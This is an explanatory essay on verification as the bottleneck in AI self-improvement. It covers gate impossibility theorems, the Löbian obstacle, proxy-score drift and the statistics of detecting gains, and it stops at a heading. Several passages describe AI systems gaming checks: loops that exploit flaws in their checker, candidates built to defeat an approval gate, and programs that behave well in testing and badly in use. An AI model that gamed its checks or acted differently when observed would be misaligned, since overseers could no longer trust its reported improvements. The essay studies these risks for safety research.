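# Verification as the binding limit when AI systems generate and improve their own designs

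## The improvement loop and what it means for checking to be its limit

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself, or helps build its replacement, and the accepted changes make it better at producing or checking the next ones. The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway version in the 1960s, and the idea remained a thought experiment for decades. Parts of the process now exist. AI systems write code, run experiments and sometimes propose designs that companies use to build later systems. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code. The essay also says that full self-improvement has not arrived and may never arrive.

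Self-improvement requires both producing a change and finding out whether it helped. Much of the argument about how fast and how safely self-improvement can go depends on finding out whether changes helped.

### The loop

A self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, training, tools or evaluation, or to those of its successor. Every such change goes through the same steps. A proposer (a model, an agent, a search program or a person) suggests it, and someone or something tests it. The gate is the procedure that then accepts or rejects the change based on the test result. Whatever the gate accepts becomes the starting point for the next proposal.

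One ordinary example of this loop is a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites part of the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training.

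Each version builds on the accepted ones before it, so a mistaken acceptance carries over into later versions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that how far the error spreads depends on what changed. An error in a single answer disappears with it, and engineers can roll back a bad update to a model's weights, but a corrupted entry in a library of skills that many agents share will spread.

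In every working loop that *Veritas* (2026) considers, someone had written the checker (the unit tests or the metric) before the loop started. Most tasks from real use arrive without a checker and stay outside the loop until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive.

### Why proposals get cheap and checks lag

An agent's proposals are text and code. A laboratory can run many copies of the agent at once, the price of output of a given quality keeps falling, and no copy has to wait for an absent colleague. Anthropic reports that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they still use compute, and that its staff have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue.

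Some checks scale just as well, such as unit tests, which can run on as many machines as one rents. Others take a fixed time however much one spends. Andrej Karpathy's small public project *karpathy/autoresearch* is an example of the second kind. An agent edits training code, trains for five minutes, keeps the edit if the model's error on held-out text went down, and repeats, for about 12 experiments an hour and 100 overnight. Nearly all of that time goes to the training runs rather than the agent's thinking. A laboratory that wants to know whether a change helps a large model has to train something closer to that size, for days or weeks, because small-scale results do not always carry over. When Anthropic had Claude agents run an open-ended safety research project from hypotheses to findings, they got a strong result that did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

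Expert attention is also scarce. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI developers. A training environment is a practice task with a built-in scoring rule, so building one involves writing a check. For environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, McIntyre needs red-teamers (people skilled at attacking systems to find their weaknesses), but he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He adds that rushing the work produces "slop".

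Other effects take a long time to appear. According to Transformer, optimists and sceptics about rapid self-improvement mostly agree that experiments which have to run one after another will cause delays. The extreme case is a drug against ageing, where finding out whether it works may take 60 years. Software has milder cases, such as a memory system that works for ten sessions but degrades after a thousand.

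Then there is the matter of what a check could even consist of. To confirm that somebody has factored a large number, multiply the factors. A proof may run to hundreds of pages and a proof checker will still get through it mechanically. There is no comparable short certificate for "this system is better in general", because the claim ranges over tasks that nobody has listed. (The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only once it holds a proof that the rewrite pays.)

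Optimists reasonably reply that AI research consists largely of code, and that in code and mathematics it is easier to check an answer than to find it. A model can produce many candidate solutions, keep those that pass and train on them. Transformer reports that this already works fairly well for filling gaps in both subjects. People still dispute whether checking remains easier when the task is to tell whether a change improved the model, rather than whether a solution passes.

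### Three questions that people run together

"Did it pass the check?" can stand for any of these:

- Is this answer right?
- Is this change an improvement?
- Is the changed system still safe?

In the speed test above, the correctness checks test whether the rewritten code still does its job. The stopwatch measures improvement only in the narrow sense of whether this code runs faster. The set-up doesn't include a safety test, and a small training script doesn't need one.

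Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from expanding the set of tasks on which any solution can be accepted. Over 36,864 paired runs of a small program-repair agent, feeding the agent counterexamples reduced its calls to the checker but did not change which tasks it could solve. Changing the agent's permissions did make one new task solvable. Someone who saw only the success rate within a fixed budget could have mistaken the first effect for the second. Lu also sets out other conditions that must hold before a successor's score counts as evidence of improvement in use. One reason for them is that when a developer picks a successor because it scored well, the score is partly luck.

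A change can be correct and useful but still unsafe. For example, an edit to an agent's harness (the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions) may let the agent skip a confirmation step. This may raise its score on every task in the suite, with every answer correct, and still leave it more dangerous than before. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) treats the safety check as a separate problem. It gives limits on gates that use statistical methods to classify changes as safe or unsafe, and shows how gates based on sound verification can avoid those limits. Accepting an unsafe change can also do more harm than accepting a useless one, which wastes a cycle, because the fault may carry into every later version, including the versions that help with the checking.

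### A limit on speed

The binding limit of a process is the stage whose speed or quality sets that of the whole, so improving the other stages helps little. The usual way to reason about it comes from computer hardware. Amdahl (1967) argued against expecting large gains from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on data-management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought engineers might halve that share in a special-purpose machine but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. This overhead alone therefore capped throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations, and the formula known as Amdahl's law came later.

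If checking takes a share c of the time in each cycle of the improvement loop, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s) times faster.

Suppose a cycle takes ten days, two of which (20%) are spent on checking. If everything else becomes 10 times faster, the other eight days shrink to 0.8 and the cycle takes 2.8 days, which is only 3.6 times faster. If everything else becomes 100 times faster, the cycle is 4.8 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the two days of checking would remain, so the cycle could be at most 5 times faster. But if checking also becomes twice as fast in the 10-fold case, the cycle takes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 days. That is 5.6 times faster than at the start, which is more than speeding up everything else could achieve alone.

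Checking also rose from 20% of the cycle to 71% (2 days out of 2.8), although it took no longer than before. Anthropic reports a similar effect in its own work, where human review became "a new bottleneck" as the volume of code grew, and cites Amdahl's law to explain it.

The 20% is illustrative, not measured, and the formula assumes a fixed amount of work done in sequence. A laboratory with more machines can test many proposals at once. The relevant measure is then its verification capacity, which is the number of changes of a given kind it can check per unit of time at a stated error rate. More hardware raises that capacity for automatic tests but does little for checks done by red-teamers. It also doesn't shorten a three-week experiment, even if a hundred of them can run in parallel.

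Better proposals can also speed up progress when the capacity for checking is fixed, whereas proposals that are merely easier to generate do not. If one proposal in ten is good, and a new model raises that to one in five, the same number of checks yields twice as many accepted improvements. Calling verification "the bottleneck" probably makes this easy to overlook.

### A limit on quality

The arithmetic above assumed a slow gate that makes no mistakes. A fast gate that makes mistakes lets bad changes through without delaying work.

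A system's true score is how well it does what people want from it, and its proxy score is the measurable stand-in that the gate uses to make its decisions. A loop that selects hard on the proxy score will tend to exploit any difference between the two. According to *Veritas*, if the checker has a flaw, the loop optimizes the flaw rather than the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows in a formal model that accepted updates can raise the proxy score in every round while the true score falls.

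That is only a possibility. Chen and colleagues describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that ran the whole post-training of a mid-sized model (the stage that shapes its behaviour after initial training on text) over several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, new candidates kept setting records on the system's development metric without improving on an external target. The system detected this and changed its search policy so that the misleading metric counted against a candidate. This is one episode, and it depended on having an external target for comparison, but it is evidence that a loop can sometimes detect that its own proxy has become misleading.

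Checking can limit speed or quality, and a team can ease one limit at the expense of the other. A team with a backlog of unreviewed changes can clear it sooner by reviewing less carefully, but more defects will then appear later. The pace of a laboratory therefore does not show whether checking limits it, because a fast laboratory may have good checks or may be proceeding before its checks are finished.

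### How good the available checks are

Chen and colleagues order the signals that a gate can use into four levels, from the most reliable to the least:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and type systems, whose acceptance guarantees a stated property.
2. Execution feedback: tests, compilers, benchmarks. This is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.
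3. Learned judges, for instance a language model that grades answers. Their acceptance is evidence and carries no guarantee, and the system under training can learn to please them.
4. A model's own confidence, or the agreement among its own answers, which is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

More reliable checks cover fewer cases. A model can output a confidence estimate for anything, while a proof checker works only where somebody has stated the property formally. Using a second copy of the proposer as the judge does not solve this, because models with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes.

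The survey's central observation is that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that search for new algorithms and have produced some of the field's best verified results, rely on the top two levels. Automated scientists, whose output needs judgement of novelty and importance, do much worse. Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law, and the way they built the corpus supports this caution. They gathered 871 papers from 2024 to 2026 with searches on seven themes, then added 379 in three areas that the first searches had covered thinly. One annotator made and corrected the classifications, which relied largely on keyword rules. Roughly one in seven of the added papers was off the subject, 74% of the whole corpus dates from 2026, and the leading laboratories' internal work is included only where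 they have published it. The survey also offers another explanation for where papers cluster. Experiments whose results are easy to check are quick to run and easy to publish, so researchers may simply do more of them.

A later count, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a related pattern. It placed 22 domains on its own five-rung ladder, from easiest to hardest to check: executable tests or exact answers, simulation, reproduction of a reported result, a physical protocol with an instrument, and an expert's grading with no ground truth. Of the 55 closed improvement loops it found, 53 were on the three easiest rungs. The exceptions were one loop in robotic manipulation and a narrow one in law that classifies criminal charges. Across the 17 domains with usable data, those on harder rungs tended to have fewer loops even after controlling for the models' capability (a partial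 correlation of −0.67), which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to models being weaker in hard-to-check domains. The link between capability and number of loops weakened once the rung was held constant (+0.45, no longer statistically significant).

The count is fairly strong evidence that checkability decides where people can build such loops at all. But it covers only seventeen domains, and the researchers assigned the rungs themselves. It is also somewhat circular, since a loop can hardly close automatically without an automatic verdict. And it records where loops exist, not how much any of them improves.

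### The thesis in two strengths

The weak form is close to a line in the survey's conclusion, that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification". On this reading, loops improve dependably where a good check exists. Without a good check, they may still improve, but nobody can know whether they have. A loop that kept improving over many rounds with no outside signal would be evidence against the weak form.

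The strong form of the claim is that checking is, or is about to become, the binding limit on AI progress as a whole, so that proposing designs faster will add little, and both the pace and the safety of self-improvement will depend on verification capacity. This is much harder to establish, because something else could become the limit first, such as compute or the choice of what to work on. Chen and colleagues argue that only half of that choice is a checking problem. Judging whether a proposed direction is sound is a form of verification, but noticing that a question is no longer worth asking is not, and a loop with perfect checks could go on answering such a question indefinitely. Anthropic likewise locates the remaining human advantage in "research taste", although it includes in taste the judgment of "which results to trust", which is also a form of checking.

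The strong form of the claim that verification is the limit would be false if progress, on a measure the loops do not optimize, kept accelerating while verification capacity did not grow. It would also be much less interesting if the resources needed to check a design fell as fast as those needed to propose one.

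## What can be proved about a gate that approves self-changes

The Gödel machine has the strictest gate in the literature. It changes itself only after finding a proof that justifies the change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) names the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that for any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved within it.

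### A machine that waits for a proof

The initial software of a Gödel machine consists of an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The programmer also supplies axioms that describe the initial software, how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, any known facts about the environment, and the positive or negative reward each event brings. The searcher produces candidate programs, each with an attempted proof. It can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own memory, so it cannot add an invalid step.

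The search succeeds when it finds a proof that switching to the candidate at a given time has higher expected utility than continuing with the present software. Expected utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. After finding such a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", which is a weaker claim than it sounds. It means that if the programmer has stated the utility function formally and the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine switches, switching now is better in expectation than waiting for the searcher to find something else. This follows because keeping the present software includes continuing the search, so its utility already counts every alternative the searcher would find later. A candidate with higher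 utility is therefore also better than waiting for any of them. But the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Consistent axioms can also misdescribe the environment, and a valid proof from false axioms can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because the search for proofs would take too much computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs programs that print proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If some program would produce a proof in a given number of steps, the searcher finds the proof within a constant multiple of that number, which counts as optimal in theoretical computer science. But the constant is one divided by the program's share. With ten possible instructions, a program 30 instructions long could get a share of 10⁻³⁰, which would make the constant 10³⁰.

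The axioms are probably the greater difficulty for today's systems. They would have to imply, for instance, that a different mix of training data makes a language model more useful to its users, and nobody knows how to write axioms that imply this. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful within its time and memory. He adds that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept for engineering, where people routinely adopt changes because of test results. His machine can also reason from observations, using axioms about probability, but somebody must first supply the axioms that connect a test result to future reward.

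### Why a prover has trouble trusting its successor

A rewrite may contain its own proof searcher, which will approve later rewrites. To approve such a successor, the current system has to establish something about proofs that do not exist yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced "tiling" agents to study this problem. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in its goals, so the pattern repeats. The straightforward way to formalize such an agent runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle, which follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

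Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. The argument goes like this, on the supposition that T does prove the sentence in quotation marks:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. T can show that if it proves ψ, it also proves φ. A proof of ψ is in effect a proof of "if T proves ψ, then φ", and T can confirm that it has proved ψ. Together these yield φ.
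3. By the supposition, a T-proof of φ makes φ true. So T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ".
4. But that sentence is ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can confirm this too, and step 3 then gives φ.

Suppose an agent that acts only when T proves an action safe is considering building a successor with the same rule and the same T. The agent knows that the successor will act only on a T-proof of safety. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it needs T to prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" for actions it has not yet examined. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this limit as a proof system being unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". If T proved the same kind of statement for every claim, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1",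 and so, by the same theorem, it would prove 0 = 1.

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. Set theory, for example, proves the consistency of any finite selection of its own axioms. So the agent could build a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. The obstacle also seems to affect a case that Schmidhuber considers easy, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster search helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, which is a claim about the reliability of the machine's own proofs.

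Some replies reduce what the agent has to prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes endorsing one judgement of a successor from endorsing every judgement it might ever make, which is much harder. One remedy it considers is to make the successor an assistant that proves theorems but may not act. The equivalent for a self-modifying program is a limit on which parts of its code it may rewrite. This works, but the part that makes the decisions stays unchanged. *Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post, suggests proving that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. Its author expects the method to be brittle.

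Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most formal models of agents use, become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves as ψ does. It proposes two replacements that avoid the obstacle. Any such replacement must weaken either the agent's trust in its own conclusions or one of the principles behind the five steps above.

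The replies that seem most promising give up the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents approve successors like themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises a similar hope for "heuristic estimators", hypothetical procedures that revise an estimate in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Nobody understands such a procedure well enough to test the idea. Pointing out that real computers are finite does not help, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, derived a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

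A laboratory can avoid this obstacle by having a fixed proof checker outside the system examine each proposed change. The engineers then rely on the checker's logic, and no system has to prove its own reliability. The obstacle returns when a change replaces the checker, or when a system gives its successor the authority to approve changes.

### A candidate that defeats every automatic gate

Most real gates run tests or use a reward model, and don't require a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, covers any automatic gate that always returns a verdict.

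An agent can be treated as a program without loss of generality, since its model weights and code together are one finite string of bits. The program's true score may be uncomputable. The gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and must answer "accept" or "reject" in finite time. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

The proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, on the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

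If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p. The gate has accepted a non-improvement, so it is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete. Since the gate always accepts or rejects, no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

The argument uses a simple score for convenience, but it works for any true score that depends only on how a program behaves and can take at least two values, one better than the other. Examples include average reward in an environment and success rate on a set of tasks.

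By Rice's theorem of 1953, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Once p is fixed, "better than p" is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a single gate their result is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem", and they claim no new mathematical technique. They add an explicit candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, extend the result to search, and explain when guarantees become possible again.

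The result extends to a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of candidates, which is all a developer needs. This gate is a searcher that reads the proposer's code and must name an improvement whenever the list contains one. The proposer can list a program q that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the other places with copies of p. If the searcher picks q or a copy of p, it has not picked an improvement. If it reports that the list has none, it is wrong, because q then outputs 1 and is an improvement.

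No randomized gate can keep its probability of error at or below 1/3 on every pair. If one did, a deterministic program could go through all the possible sequences of coin flips, compute the gate's exact chance of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. This program would be sound and complete, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate. A gate with a memory fails on a different candidate in each of its states. The theorem does not cover a gate that asks a person, since a person is not a program in the model, but this exemption gives little information about how reliable people are.

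Either guarantee is easy to have alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The Gödel machine has a more useful one-sided guarantee because it accepts only proved improvements, but the theorem implies that it misses infinitely many true ones. A program can list, one by one, all the improvements that a given proof system can prove, but no program can list all the true ones, because p may score 0 by running forever and no finite observation confirms that. If the proof-based gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would give a complete list, which no program can produce.

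### What time limits restore and what they hide

The construction fails if the gate has a fixed time limit. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for at most a fixed number of steps, counts an unfinished run as a failure, and considers a fixed number of proposals. Then it can try them all, and it is sound and complete for the score within the time limit. The self-referring candidate has to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit, so it doesn't finish in time and scores 0.

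Real loops already work within such limits, but they may escape the impossibility only in principle, because "can try them all" refers to what is computable at all, however long it takes. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, provided that the possible actions and observations are finite in number, the probabilities are known fractions, and each step has a limit on computing. Even then, an environment with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps has up to 10²⁰ histories, which nobody would evaluate exhaustively.

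The more serious cost is that the guarantee now concerns a proxy score. Moser and colleagues show what can happen over several rounds with a chain of programs facing a benchmark with a time limit. With ten tasks it looks like this:

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
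| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update takes two tasks that the program solved correctly but slowly, and makes it solve one quickly and fail the other. The benchmark score counts only fast solutions, so it rises with every update. A gate that is sound and complete for this proxy score therefore accepts every update, and the system loses half its original ability even without an adversary or self-reference.

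The starting program is contrived, since it can do everything and scores zero, and a developer who noticed that would change the time limit. But the chain shows that a system can get worse even when every accepted update has passed a perfect test of the proxy. A test with a long enough limit reveals the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest short tests in each round and longer ones from time to time. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to that schedule.

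### Searching better and accepting more

Lu defines two sets of tasks to make the distinction between better search and wider acceptance precise. A system's native reach is the set of tasks for which an acceptable solution exists using the tools, information and permissions it has by default. Its closure frontier is the set for which an acceptable solution exists using anything the current rules allow. Neither set depends on how often the system finds such a solution.

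An update can make solutions easier to find without changing either set. It can turn something optional into a default, which enlarges the native reach within the same frontier. Or it can take the system past the old frontier. Lu proves that this last kind of update is possible only if the new system uses something the old rules did not permit, or its checker accepts something the old checker would have rejected. The proof is elementary, but auditors can use it to narrow their search to these two changes.

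The programs in Lu's repair experiment are small trees of logical operations on four or eight yes-or-no inputs. Each junction combines two values with AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of the two is true), and the starting program uses AND at every junction. A task is a table giving the correct output for every combination of inputs. The agent may change the operation at certain junctions, and the checker compares the changed program's outputs with the whole table.

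Lu compared two search agents. The blind agent submitted candidates in a fixed order until the checker accepted one. The other agent received a counterexample with every rejection, which was an input on which the candidate had failed, and it skipped all later candidates that failed on any saved counterexample. Both agents tried every solvable task under 16 different orderings, which gave the 36,864 paired runs. The largest case, with eight inputs and every junction open to change, has 2,187 solvable tasks, and both agents solved all of them. The blind agent called the checker 1,094 times on average, about halfway through the list. The agent with counterexamples averaged 10.42 calls and never needed more than 35.

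Permissions had the opposite effect. When the agent could change only the lowest row of junctions, 81 tasks were solvable. One of the tasks out of reach asks for an output of 1 when all of the first four inputs are 1 or all of the last four are. If the first four inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into a zero, so the right half of the tree yields 0 whatever the agent does there. The agent can't change the AND at the top, which then outputs 0, so no search can solve the task. Letting the agent change the remaining junctions makes the task solvable, but it also makes searching harder, raising the blind agent's average from 41 calls to 1,094.

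If checks are the scarce resource, a hundredfold reduction in calls to the checker is a large gain, and it comes from a checker that returns a counterexample with each rejection. There are good reasons not to expect the same gain elsewhere. The agent still goes through the same list of candidates on its own, so total computation falls by much less. The experiment also involved no language model. Its checker is perfect and its counterexamples are always true, whereas a failed training run returns a poor score that rules out few other ideas with certainty.

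### Why the puzzle analogy breaks down

The optimists' argument that checking is easier than finding has an exact counterpart in complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check that fast. Deciding whether a school can arrange its lessons without clashes is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a finished timetable, however long it took to find. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

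Claims in NP have the form "there is an answer that passes". But the claim that a new system is better in general, read strictly, means that it does at least as well as the old one on every task and better on some task. Each task may be quick to check, but about 10³⁰ tasks can be described in just 100 bits. A single task on which the new system does worse refutes the claim, so it can serve as a short certificate that a change is harmful. There may be no short certificate that a good change is good.

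In a small example from Lu, a function should return an item from a list of three, or a default value if the requested position does not exist. A faulty repair guards only against positions that are too high. It passes tests at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at position −1 it returns the last item instead of the default. Checking all eight positions in the permitted range exposes the fault. Nobody could check 10³⁰ positions, and a critic that tests only some of them, even well-chosen ones, leaves the rest unchecked.

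Searching for a change that survives every challenge combines the two forms, "there is a change" and "for every challenge". Complexity theorists place such problems one level above NP. A short certificate can sometimes replace checking every challenge. For example, two circuits made only of XOR operations behave identically exactly when their lists of coefficients agree, so comparing two short lists shows whether the circuits agree on every input. But Lu points out that if every claim at this level had certificates that a single fast procedure could check, the level would collapse into NP, which few theorists expect.

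This is a limited guide to practice, because complexity classes describe how the hardest cases scale, and the patches that a laboratory reviews this month may all be easy. Also, when people call a system better, they usually mean better on average over the work they have for it. A fair sample of tasks can estimate that average without a certificate, and the precision depends on how many tasks are sampled, not on how many exist. The estimate can be wrong, though, and the chance of error adds up when a loop selects repeatedly (Lu sets out an error budget for this). An average can also hide a rare disaster.

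An average also requires someone to decide which tasks count and what a good answer is. Lu also shows that if two possible goals have no acceptable answer in common, and nothing available to the system reveals which one applies, a gate that is sound for both must accept nothing. More computing power will not help in that situation, because the system lacks information about what someone wants.

### Good gates in spite of the theorems

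Engineers verify programs despite Rice's theorem. The type checker in a programming language rejects some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite them in a form it accepts. A gate for self-modifications can likewise refuse whatever it cannot analyse. It will miss infinitely many improvements, but that matters only if the missed ones are valuable and have no equivalent that the gate can analyse. Schmidhuber similarly argued in 2003 that the infinite range of cases behind Rice's theorem is irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its life. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or good gates for restricted settings. They suggest, among other things, update languages whose effects a program can decide, and gates with more computing power than the proposer. They leave open which restriction restores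 which guarantee.

A real proposer can produce something close to the candidate constructed with Kleene's theorem without using the theorem. A program that can tell testing from actual use can behave well during testing and badly in use, without running the gate inside itself. A proposer that learns from accepted and rejected proposals also builds a model of the gate, even if nobody intended it to. Generating candidates without feedback from the gate would block the construction, but most improvement loops learn from that feedback. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether proposers do exploit their gates, and how soon.

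Wrongly rejected changes are harder to study than wrongly accepted ones. Someone monitoring the system will eventually notice a wrongly accepted change in use, but a wrongly rejected one normally never runs. A laboratory with a strict gate will therefore know little about what it is missing unless it deliberately tries some of the changes it rejected.

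## How much testing it takes to detect a real improvement

A gate usually runs the old and new versions of a system on a sample of tasks and compares their success rates. This comparison is a statistical test, so it can show an improvement that is due to luck or miss a real one. The test's significance level is the probability that it shows a difference when there is none. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. A developer who wants few false alarms, high power and the ability to detect small gains needs many tasks.

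### Telling 71% from 70%

Suppose the old version would solve a share p₁ of all the tasks that matter and the new version a share p₂, and each runs on its own random sample. The number of tasks needed per version is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the conventional 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is about 7.85. The term in square brackets measures how much results vary from task to task. To detect a rise from 70% to 71%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.416 / 0.0001, or about 32,600 tasks per version. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of tasks, to about 131,000 per version. A larger rise, from 70% to 80%, takes only about 290 tasks per version to detect.

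Few benchmarks have tens of thousands of tasks. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, points out that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. It re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Running both versions on the same tasks (pairing), as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends, can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks that both versions solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. If the versions disagree on a share d of the tasks and the real difference is Δ, the number of shared tasks needed is about 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ². For example, if the new version fixes 5.5% of tasks and breaks 4.5%, d is 10%, the gain is 1 point, and about 7,800 shared tasks are enough.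 If the versions disagree on only 2% of tasks, the same gain takes about 1,600. Two unrelated systems with these success rates would disagree on about 42% of tasks, and pairing would save nothing. Pairing therefore helps most with small edits, so it suits a loop that makes many of them.

Language models also answer the same question differently from run to run, and sampling several answers per question reduces this part of the noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which this lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. However, repeats can't make up for having too few different tasks.

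All of this assumes that the developer estimates the noise correctly. A score's standard error is the typical size of its error due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a test designed to report a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time would do so 24 to 43% of the time.

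Improvements also take more testing to detect as a system approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are small. It takes about 430 tasks per version to detect a halving of the failure rate from 10% to 5%, and about 4,700 to detect a halving from 1% to 0.5%. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that, in the worst case, the expected number of test runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score, no matter how the procedure chooses its tasks. A developer can avoid this by moving to harder tasks, which someone has to write.

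### How many accepted changes are real

Even a gate with good power and few false alarms can accept mostly useless changes, if most proposals are useless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are real gains, and that the gate passes 80% of these and 5% of the rest. It accepts 16 real improvements and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the accepted changes are real. In general, with a share π of real gains among the proposals, power P and a false-acceptance rate α,

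share real = πP / [πP + (1 − π)α]

This formula does not depend on the number of proposals. Ten thousand proposals of the same quality would give 160 real improvements and 490 false ones. The loop would find more real improvements, but the developer would be no better at telling them from the false ones.

What does raise the share is better proposals or a stricter gate. If knowledge of the field lets a proposer discard bad ideas beforehand, so that 200 of the 1,000 proposals are real gains, the same gate accepts 160 real and 40 false changes. Alternatively, the developer can lower the false-acceptance rate from 5% to 0.1%. The gate then passes about one false change along with the 16 real ones, and keeping the power at 80% takes only about 2.5 times as many tasks. (The 5% test in the previous examples is two-sided, so half of its false alarms are apparent losses. A gate built on it would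 pass about 25 useless changes, not 49.)

The severity of false acceptances also matters. A test with a 5% false-acceptance rate, sized to detect a 1-point gain, will accept a change that lowers the score by 1 point only about once in 55,000 tries. Nearly all false acceptances therefore have little effect on the measured score. They complicate the system and waste effort, but they don't ruin it. This is a strong counterargument to the arithmetic above, but it applies only to what the test measures, which may not include safety.

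### The best of many candidates

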